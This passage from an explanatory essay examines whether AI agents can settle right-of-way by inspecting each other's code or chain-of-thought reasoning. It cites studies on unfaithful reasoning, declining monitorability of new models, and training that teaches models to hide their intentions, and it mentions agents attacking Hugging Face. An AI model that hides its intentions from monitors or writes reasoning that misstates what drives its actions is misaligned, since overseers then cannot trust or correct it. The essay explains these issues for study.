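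Agents would need a right-of-way rule even if they could inspect each other perfectly. Two identical agents that read all of each other's code would learn only that they are identical. If each is programmed to wait when it sees that the other will go, and to go when it sees that the other will wait, their programs allow either one to go first, so they still need a way to decide which one does.

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Another agent could check it for a plan to yield, but this helps only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects the reasoning that produced the action. *Lie to Me* tested faithfulness, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites research on 12 openly available models in which it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. The latter paper also cites a 2025 study in which models that had used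 a hint to reach an answer mentioned the hint in only 1–20% of cases. These tests concern how models explain their answers, so the figures aren't the probability that an agent will follow a stated plan to yield. But they vary too much for an agent to trust the reasoning of a model it doesn't know.

The newest models' reasoning may be harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well observers can monitor the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, compared with its earlier models. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but said its reasoning was still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading developers reports all five measures they recommend. Developers also have reasons to keep the full reasoning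 text private, since competitors could use it to train their own models.

If agents yielded to any agent whose reasoning showed a firm decision to go, companies would have a motive to train their models to write firm decisions. The reasoning could then become no more reliable than a declared claim. Davies and Bearman describe a related problem, in which training that penalises certain content in a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions without changing its behaviour.

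Inspecting an agent is more useful before or after an encounter than during it. A platform could examine an agent's code before admitting it, or test whether it yields when the rule requires. After a breach, the agent's developer could search its reasoning for signs that the breach was deliberate. OpenAI has said its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but the system wasn't running at the time.
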